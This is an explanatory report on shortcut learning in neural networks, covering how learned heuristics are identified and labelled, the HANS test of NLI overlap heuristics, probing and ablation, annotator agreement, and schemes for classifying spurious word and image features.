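# How the heuristics learned by AI systems are labelled as useful, misleading or dead ends

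## What a learned heuristic is, and what a label says about it

Most modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. To build a system that diagnoses chest X-rays, for example, engineers collect many X-rays with their correct diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those diagnoses. The system has then learned whatever rule those parameters carry out. Very often this rule is a heuristic, meaning a simple rule that gives right answers for some of the task's inputs but not all of them.

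A learned heuristic may serve the task, or it may hold only in the data that the engineers collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others, the model could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. The token is the cue, meaning the property of the input that the heuristic responds to. Researchers call a rule a shortcut when it does well on data like the training data but fails where the intended solution would succeed.

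Researchers now sort such rules, and the parts of a model that carry them, into categories. They may label an image feature as belonging to the object, a neuron as doing nothing, or a reasoning step as a wrong turn. Whether to believe such a label depends on how models learn rules and on what the person applying the label is claiming.

### How training picks a rule

A training run needs a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer, and an optimiser, which adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. Neither refers to the rule behind the output, so two rules that give the same answers on the training data have the same loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, gives the example of a model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Engineers supply photographs and labels, but no information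 about what makes a bird a waterbird. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model that responds to the background will get most of the answers right.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer, fully connected neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers tested it on pictures in which position no longer went with class, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to rely on position and had learned nothing usable about what the objects look like.

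Nothing in the training pictures could have separated the two rules. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, makes this its main lesson: position and shape are both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. People expect it anyway, because people sort objects by shape. (The position rule isn't even especially simple by human lights. Neither "top" nor "right" settles the class on its own, and the network has to combine them.)

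The problem has an older name, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in its questioners' posture and faces. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine-learning models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, and "Clever Hans behaviour" is now used alongside "shortcut" and "spurious correlation".

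Geirhos and colleagues trace a model's preference among rules that fit the data to the combination of its architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut. The most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. But simplicity does not fully explain which rule a model learns. The Darmstadt survey cites work in which models learned the shortcut even where it was no easier to learn, and other work in which they learned it because the relevant features were noisier than the spurious ones.

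The preference can also change during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate coloured handwritten digits below five from the rest. The colour, red or green, mostly matched the correct answer. The networks learned to use the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant cue only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the class. Updating the parameters on smaller batches of examples weakened that reliance. So networks trained on the same task with the same two cues can learn different rules, depending on a setting unrelated to either cue.

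### From every possible rule to the intended one

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups, where each group is what remains of the previous one after a further test.

The outermost group contains every possible rule, including ones that don't work. For example, a model could answer "star" whenever it finds a white pixel. Moons contain white pixels too, so this rule fails on the training pictures, and the training score is enough to eliminate it.

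The rules that survive fit the training data, but some fit only those particular pictures. A memorised list of pictures and answers would be an extreme case. To catch such rules, researchers split their data at random before training and hold one part back as a test set. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution (the data are "i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed). A rule that succeeds on the training data but fails on the test set relies on what Geirhos and colleagues call overfitting features.

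Rules that pass both tests score high on benchmark leaderboards. The toy example has at least three such rules, which classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A larger i.i.d. test set won't help to tell them apart, because the new pictures contain the same regularities. That requires out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training data. For example, the pixel-counting rule fails when the size of the objects varies at random, and the position rule fails when stars are moved into the moons' corners. Each of these tests exposes only the rule whose cue it changes, so a model that passes one may still be using another shortcut that nobody thought to test.

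Researchers sometimes get a similar contrast from an ordinary test set. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal cases. Human annotators marked the case descriptions that revealed the outcome, explicitly or by implication, and the researchers compared the models' performance on those descriptions with their performance on the rest. A large gap would mean that the models' overall accuracy came partly from phrases that would not be available before a case was decided.

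The intended solution, at the centre, passes the i.i.d. test and also behaves as intended on the o.o.d. tests. Training and held-back scores don't depend on what anyone wanted the model to learn, but o.o.d. scores do, because someone has to decide which answers count as correct. A tester who moves a star into a corner where moons appeared in training and still expects "star" has already decided that the model should go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and they say a good o.o.d. test must have a well-defined intended solution. Testing a model on white noise after training it on photographs changes the distribution but doesn't meet this requirement, because there is no right answer.

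The labels would swap if the purpose were different. For a device meant to report which pair of corners an object sits in, the position rule would be the intended solution and the shape rule would be the shortcut. The Darmstadt survey makes the same point about its bird example, where classifying by habitat would make the background the relevant feature and the correlation with the bird's appearance spurious.

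### Useful, misleading, dead end

Research groups use many different categories for heuristics, so this report compares them using three working labels. A heuristic is useful if relying on it improves results on the cases that matter for the stated purpose. It is misleading if it pushes the model toward wrong answers on cases that matter, even if it helps elsewhere. It is a dead end if the model learned or tried it and it contributes nothing to the result. This is not an established scheme, and no research group uses exactly these three words as its categories.

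"Dead end" in particular covers three situations that have little in common:

- A rule can be idle, meaning that it is there in the finished model and makes no difference to the output. To find out, one has to intervene on the finished model.
- A model can abandon a rule during training. The colour rule in the coloured digits is a near case, though overtaken is a better word than abandoned. The evidence lies in copies of the model saved along the way.
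- A line of reasoning can be unproductive. A model that writes out its working may try a substitution, get nowhere and turn back. This says little about the model in general, since the same substitution may solve the next problem.

The nearest thing to the yardstick in the literature comes from Li and colleagues, who divide features into core, shortcut and noise. A feature in their sense is a property of the input that takes exactly as many values as there are classes. It is core if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share the true label. It is noise if sharing its value has zero covariance with sharing the label. A shortcut they define only by comparison, and relative to a particular model $f$. Take all pairs of inputs that differ in feature $\alpha$ and match in feature $\beta$, and compute

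$$S_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\right]$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $\delta$ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if not. $S_\beta$ is the same average over pairs that match in $\alpha$ and differ in $\beta$. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and half the difference is the shortcut bias, which runs from 0 to 1.

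In the digits example, let $\alpha$ be the colour and $\beta$ the digit class. A model that uses only colour gives a red seven and a green seven different answers although they have the same true label, which scores 0 − 1 = −1. It gives a red two and a red seven the same answer although their labels differ, which scores 1 − 0 = +1. The bias is then 1, the maximum. For a model that uses only the digit, both averages are 0 and so is the bias.

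Li and colleagues prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to any feature, and that whenever a model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, some shortcut relative to the core feature exists. Much of the second result comes from how broadly they define a shortcut. The model's own output, treated as a feature, will generally qualify as one in any model that makes mistakes, whatever causes them.

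Their categories also fit the yardstick less neatly than the names suggest. Whether a detail is noise depends on the data, not on whether the model uses it. A large network can memorise its training examples using details that have nothing to do with the answer, so noise isn't always idle. The categories also still depend on the designers' intention, because someone has to supply the true label, $Y$.

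A rule's working label can change with the inputs. The position rule, for example, is perfect on one set of star pictures and worthless on another. A single model may also hold many narrow rules, each right over its own small range of inputs. Some researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and a reader learns very little from one label for the whole bag.

### Three questions behind one label

When someone calls a learned rule useful or misleading, the claim could rest on an answer to any of these:

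- What does the rule respond to?
- Does the model use it?
- Is using it good?

They need different evidence, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one and reporting another.

Researchers usually find out what part of a language model responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can miss a feature's effect on the model's output. A feature here is a single neuron or a direction in the model's internal activations. One feature became active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, so a label based on inputs would have described it as a commerce feature. When the researchers amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. The feature promotes the idea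 of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Across several models, descriptions based on activating inputs were generally better at predicting what activates a feature and worse at capturing its effect on the output.

The same work gives a reason for caution about the label "idle". Researchers tend to call a feature dead when nothing in their sample of text activates it, but other inputs might. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activated some supposedly dead features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, by starting from what those features would do to the output.

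Even if we correctly identify what information a model represents, we may not know whether the model uses it. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to predict some property from the model's internal activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested what a successful probe proves. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision, and then probed the trained models for tense. In one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same architecture had trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

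The tense information, which the task didn't require, came largely from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for that architecture dropped to about 61%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode a property well above chance even when it is scattered through the data as random noise. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the property.

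Language models that count letters can encode the right count without using it. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes recover the right count from most layers of several models with over 80% accuracy, whether or not the model answers correctly. The accuracy is lower at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The count would be useful if it reached the output, but at present it is closer to unused.

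To show that a model uses a property, one has to intervene on the model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the method of Elazar and colleagues (2021), who erase a property from a model's internal representation and measure how its behaviour changes. As a control, they erase the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any damage might reduce performance a little. They concluded that how well a probe can read a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. Removing or neutralising part of a model in this way is called ablation.

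In the tribunal study, an audit of 5,000 three-word phrases used a language model to list 200 that were likely to reveal the outcome, among them "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". The list describes the text and doesn't show that any predictor relied on those phrases. The researchers therefore also examined the weights their best linear model gave these phrases, and in ablation experiments they treated the list as a proxy for the phrases a predictor uses.

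Whether a cue is good to use depends on what the model will be used for, so inspecting the model can't settle the question. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) concerns systems that predict how well different algorithms will perform on a given problem. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part provides information about the answer beyond what the core part provides, but during deployment it adds nothing. Everything in this definition can be measured once someone has specified the deployment conditions, which depend on the system's purpose. Other researchers call a correlation spurious for other reasons, such as the lack of a causal link, and may disagree about whether a given cue is spurious.

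### How far two annotators agree

Many labels come from people, or from AI models used in their place, and annotators disagree. The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. When one label is much more common than the other, this measure makes annotators look more consistent than they are.

Suppose two annotators each go through 100 visual features and mark every one as "core", meaning part of the object, or "spurious". Each marks 86 as core and 14 as spurious, and they agree on 90. Now imagine that both had handed out their labels at random, in those same proportions. They would both say "core" on 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74%, of the features and both say "spurious" on 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. So chance alone gives agreement of about 76%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the annotators covered:

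$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} \approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think about disagreement. These two annotators disagree on 10 features, about 42% of the 24 expected by chance.

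In a medical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians judged 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and agreed on 17 (85%). Their agreement was lower than the 90% above, but their kappa was higher, at 0.69. One obstetrician had marked 30% of the recordings as abnormal and the other 45%, much closer to an even split, so chance could explain only 52% agreement.

Kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined, so a score reported without that definition is hard to interpret. If chance means tossing a fair coin for every feature, expected agreement is 50% and the two annotators' kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.80 for the same labels.

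Looking at the rarer label alone can also help, especially when the goal is to catch spurious features. The two annotators in the example called the same number of features spurious, so their 10 disagreements must split five and five. That leaves 81 features that both called core and 9 that both called spurious. They therefore agreed on fewer than half of the 19 features that at least one of them called spurious. Vanbelle and colleagues compare a rate that low to the second observer flipping a coin.

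High agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are right, either. Two annotators who both treat every background as spurious will have a kappa of 1, but both will be wrong about the birds if the designers wanted to classify them by habitat.

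## Misleading word cues in language inference

In natural language inference, the task Ravichander and colleagues used in their probing experiments, each example pairs a first sentence, the premise, with a second, the hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while the label is neutral if the premise is that someone lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that they have a house there.

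The answer should depend on how the two sentences relate, but the way researchers collect training data often lets a model guess it from one word. MNLI, the training set behind most of the work below, contains 392,702 pairs, with hypotheses written by crowdworkers. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds a "not". Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that this link between negation and contradiction appears in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions.

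Negation is one of many such cues. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) groups them into particular words, overlap between two texts, the position of the answer, and writing style. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, also covers all four.

### Three rules, one inside another

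The best-known labels for overlap cues come from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models trained on MNLI would learn to predict "entailment" using three rules, each based on a way the hypothesis can reuse words from the premise.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
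| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

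The three rules are nested. The words of a grammatical unit stand next to each other, so every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. "The actor slept", in the bottom row, therefore meets all three conditions, and a model that wrongly accepts it could be following any of the rules. A model that accepts "The lawyer danced" could be following either the subsequence rule or the lexical overlap rule. Of the three, only the lexical overlap rule would lead a model to accept the example that swaps the doctors and the lawyer.

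All three rules work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. The two narrower rules are each right about 95% of the time. The 261 exceptions may not do much to stop a model from learning the lexical overlap rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first for everything else.

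### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models had learned these heuristics. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being implausible. They also categorized each pair under the narrowest heuristic it fits. When a model fails on a pair, that heuristic would explain the error, but the model may have used a different rule.

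HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, split evenly across its examples. A model that follows the rules will answer "entailment" every time, so it will score 100% on the entailment examples, 0% on the non-entailment examples and 50% overall.

The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested came close to this. They were nearly perfect where the answer was entailment but mostly scored below 10% where it was non-entailment. One was BERT, a Google language model that was then the state of the art. In contrast, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

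This is good evidence that the models' behaviour resembled the rules, but the match was imperfect. BERT did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs. If it had only been applying the subsequence rule, it would have failed both equally, since every constituent is a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence pairs may have been harder, or that BERT had learned a broad rule with exceptions. BERT recognised 49% of the time that "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't imply that the doctor resigned, but it never recognised that the sentence doesn't imply that the lawyer danced.

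BERT also scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. Other research had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably failed because it had not learned from MNLI that inference depends on this distinction.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS, though it is less clear that they had learned to reason about syntax. In one run, the researchers left out the passive sentences whose answer was entailment but kept the other passive sentences. BERT then got 0% on the omitted sentences. It had plausibly replaced the old misleading heuristic with a new one, which was to reject any pair with a passive premise.

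### Results for newer models

Small models still fail in much the same way. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that the standard version of BERT scores 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI. It scores 9.5% on the lexical overlap pairs whose correct answer is non-entailment. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google.

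Larger models do better, especially with worked examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a 530-billion-parameter model that scored 52% on HANS with no examples in its prompt and up to 73% with examples. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no examples. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so 82% is a poor guide to what frontier models can do now.

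When larger models fail, they tend to err in the same direction as the models of 2019. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that they favoured "entailment" on pairs built around all three heuristics. For most of them, the lexical overlap pairs were the easiest and the constituent pairs the hardest. Gemini-Pro, for example, scored 76.2% on standard pairs but 47.2% on the constituent ones. Word overlap also seems to help current models on less artificial text. In tests of inferences from metaphors, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was mostly higher on the original pairs than on paraphrased versions with fewer words in common.

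A better HANS score doesn't always mean better reasoning. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning, which raised its score on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered its score on MNLI from 91% to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences in wording, which made GPT-4o answer "non-entailment" more often. That helps on HANS, where the hard half of the test consists of near-identical sentences with that answer, but it requires no more understanding of syntax than the overlap rule does.

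Tests of other shortcuts show a similar gap between small and large models. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. A simple statistical formula based on surface cues predicted smaller models' choices better than the models' own estimates of the lengths did. Models with 32 billion parameters used their numerical knowledge more when it was more reliable, while models with 7 to 8 billion did not. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on judging whether logical syllogisms were valid. Six scored above 95% and five scored below 70%. The weaker models may have been judging whether the conclusion sounded believable.

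*Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for heuristics inside a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reports a small number of neurons whose activity correlated with whether a HANS pair belonged to the lexical overlap category. Each HANS category has its own sentence templates, so the neurons might be responding to the templates, and it would be premature to call them "lexical overlap neurons". Zhao and colleagues leave testing whether the neurons affect the model's answers to future work.

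### A hundred copies of one model

Many of the results above come from one trained copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, checked how much this matters by training BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples, both of which depend on the random seed.

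On new MNLI pairs, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average. Their accuracy varied much more on HANS. It ranged from 5% to 55% on the lexical overlap pairs whose correct answer was non-entailment, and from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, on the subject-object swaps within that group.

The summary "BERT uses the lexical overlap heuristic" describes some trained copies of BERT well and others badly. The copy in the original HANS study scored 0% on subject-object swaps. With another seed, the same procedure might have produced a copy that got two thirds of them right, and the MNLI score would not have shown the difference. For these sentences, a label like "misleading" must apply to a particular trained copy. For passive sentences, it can reasonably apply to BERT trained on MNLI in general, because no copy got more than 4%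 of the non-entailed ones right.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many parameter settings fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a training run reaches depends on chance. Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found some support for this. They took the five copies that did best on the lexical overlap pairs and the five that did worst, and blended the parameters of two copies at a time in varying proportions. Blends of two copies from the worst group still worked well, while blends of one copy from each group tended to do badly. Sorting all 100 copies by how well they blend gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The copies that rely on overlap therefore seem to have reached a different solution,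 rather than a weaker version of the same one.

Variation between random seeds also complicates claims that a model has stopped using a shortcut. When BERT's training discouraged the shortcuts *UNMASK* had identified, its accuracy on the hard lexical overlap pairs averaged 54% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Simpler ways of identifying shortcuts led to about 40%, but the researchers ran those with only one seed because their computing budget was limited. The 14-point gap is hard to interpret when scores vary this much between seeds.

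Few groups can afford to train a very large model many times over, so its HANS score is usually a sample of one.

### Whether a single word can have a label

The overlap heuristics are clearly wrong as rules of inference, but it is harder to say when a correlation between one word and the answer is wrong. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all such correlations are spurious in a language understanding task. On this view, $p(y \mid x_i)$, the probability of label $y$ given that word $x_i$ is present, should be the same for every label. This applies even to "amazing" in a film review. Most reviews that contain the word are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't decide on the word alone.

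Gardner and colleagues say that such a word is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but a red herring if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. By the standard used here, "amazing" would be useful for the first purpose and misleading for the second.

They also explain why these correlations are so common. Suppose that someone writing examples starts with a balanced stock, in which half of those containing "amazing" are positive. Each time the word comes up in a negative example, the writer throws the example away with probability $r$. The share of positive examples among those that remain is

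$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the share is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back towards 50%.

Gardner and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and ran it on SNLI, an older inference dataset with three labels and a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. Under their significance threshold, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough, compared with an expected 33%. The test therefore flags many words, including "for" and "to", which appear with the neutral label slightly more often than expected.

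Models do pick up on these words. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model only a single word, its probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on average for strongly flagged words than for weakly flagged ones. Single words are unusual input, though, and a word that affects a model's prediction on its own may matter much less in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that a model shouldn't depend on, say, negation being rare, but he objects to treating every correlation the same way. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Also, changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, whereas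 changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

His argument is based on a toy grammar in which each review has a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. In one version, 75% of pizza reviews are positive and 75% of sushi reviews are negative. The food then predicts the sentiment, although changing the food in a review would never change its sentiment. This correlation would fail in a town that prefers sushi, and it is the kind most people mean when they call a correlation spurious.

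In another version, half of the positive reviews use a positive adjective ("was delicious") and half negate a negative one ("wasn't disappointing"). Likewise, half of the negative reviews use a negative adjective and half negate a positive one. Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, so both pass the test of Gardner and colleagues, yet changing either one would reverse the sentiment. Correlation and causal effect can therefore each occur without the other.

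I find Eisenstein's case convincing as far as labels are concerned.

A test that flags "for" and "to" along with "pizza" flags too many words to show which cues will cause trouble. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends the same reasoning from single words to some combinations of words, which flags even more cues. The test has the advantage of needing only the data, whereas Eisenstein's approach needs someone to say what affects what. He accepts this requirement and argues that "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness" is possible without knowledge of the task.

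Eisenstein's approach also doesn't explain why researchers worry when a model associates "not" with a label, but worry much less about "delicious". The two words are equivalent in the toy grammar, because changing either can reverse the answer. Eisenstein concedes that singling out negation needs some further justification.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a scheme that separates "pizza" from "not". They ask two questions about a cue. If we took it away, would the correct label change? If we put it in, would it produce the label? In symbols, take a label $y$ and a text in which the cue could appear. Let $Y_1$ be the correct label of the text with the cue in it, and $Y_0$ the correct label once something else has replaced the cue. The probability of necessity is

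$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_0 \neq y \mid \text{cue present},\ Y_1 = y)$$

and the probability of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Y_1 = y \mid \text{cue absent},\ Y_0 \neq y)$$

Both are then averaged over the texts in which the cue might appear. They concern the correct label, not any model's answer, so they describe only what a good model should respond to.

The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if another director's name replaces "Spielberg", so the name's probability of necessity (PN) is 0. Putting "Spielberg" into a negative review leaves it negative, so the name's probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 0. A few sentences are exceptions (comparing a film to *Titanic* may well be praise), which is one reason to average PN and PS across sentences.

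The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contains a negation word and is labelled a contradiction of the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Replacing "not" with "probably" removes the contradiction, so PN is high here. To judge sufficiency, we add "not" to hypotheses that don't contradict the premise. "The differential will grow" becomes a contradiction, but "The bank will mention it" was neutral and stays neutral as "The bank will not mention it". Whether adding "not" creates a contradiction depends on the context, so PS is well below 1.

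Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS. By that measure both cues are spurious, and they admit that almost any cue in language would be. PN provides the useful distinction. They call a cue irrelevant if PN and PS are both low, as with the director, and necessary but not sufficient if PN is high and PS is low, as with "not". Word overlap is also necessary but not sufficient, since changing a shared word usually breaks an entailment.

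They mostly assign these labels by judgement. As a check, they had a language model replace the cue in 20 randomly chosen examples and relabelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are far above 0.

The scheme labels the negation shortcut, "answer 'contradiction' if there is a 'not'", as misleading. But any correct rule also has to take account of "not", because a model that could no longer detect the word could not tell "will grow" from "will not grow".

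### What happens when researchers remove a cue

Joshi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. They created an irrelevant cue by adding "!!" to a quarter of the MNLI examples and arranging for 90% of those to be neutral. They used word overlap as a necessary cue.

They first balanced the data by discarding examples until each label was equally common with and without the cue. They then trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. When the cue was punctuation, the model did about equally well on both groups. When the cue was overlap, a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the answer was entailment, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" means the same as "entire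 week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

Next, they erased the cue from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding and removing the directions from which a simple probe can read it. Erasing punctuation made little difference to accuracy. Erasing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs whose answer is non-entailment, the pairs that the overlap heuristic gets wrong. Removing the cue had also removed the combinations of cue and context that the model needed.

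This helps explain why training against a spurious cue can make it easier for a probe to find. A model that understands "not good" has to represent "not", so the probe's success doesn't mean the training failed. Joshi and colleagues found that overlap stayed about as easy for a probe to find after each of the four debiasing methods they tried. The punctuation cue became much harder to find after two of the methods but hardly changed after the other two, so the contrast between the cues is less clear than their summary suggests.

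Necessary cues are also difficult to test for. A tester can swap a director's name and see whether the model's answer changes, but removing "not" should change the answer. The tester therefore has to keep the cue and vary the rest of the sentence, which brings in new difficulties. HANS has this problem because its pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably". Some of the errors may come from those constructions rather than from reliance on overlap. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the HANS non-entailment pairs right, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs from MNLI. For BERT the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%.

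Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme doesn't provide a training method. A later paper, *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024), attempts one. It estimates necessity and sufficiency for the features in a classifier's last layer and trains the classifier to give more weight to features that score high on both. A feature can combine several words, so "not good" might qualify even though "not" alone wouldn't.

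Joshi and colleagues thought that large language models might handle cues like negation better, partly because these models represent many grammatical constructions well, and partly because they can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, avoiding the biases of a large training set. The evidence from 2024 was mixed at best. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 15 to 35% on examples built around negation, depending on the prompt.

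## Image features sorted by crowdworkers as core or spurious

Joshi and colleagues labelled word cues mostly by their own judgement. Paid crowdworkers supplied a much larger set of labels for images. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers whether the visual features a network uses to recognise an object belong to that object. The pictures come from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training photographs for each.

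Singla and Feizi call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object's definition. They call it spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but isn't part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid".

### Choosing which features to label

A feature here is one neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained copy, meaning that its training images included small changes designed to make it fail. Such a network is less accurate on ordinary photographs, but its neurons are easier to interpret. Altering a picture to excite one of them makes something recognisable, such as a set of wires, more prominent, whereas doing the same with an ordinary network mostly produces noise.

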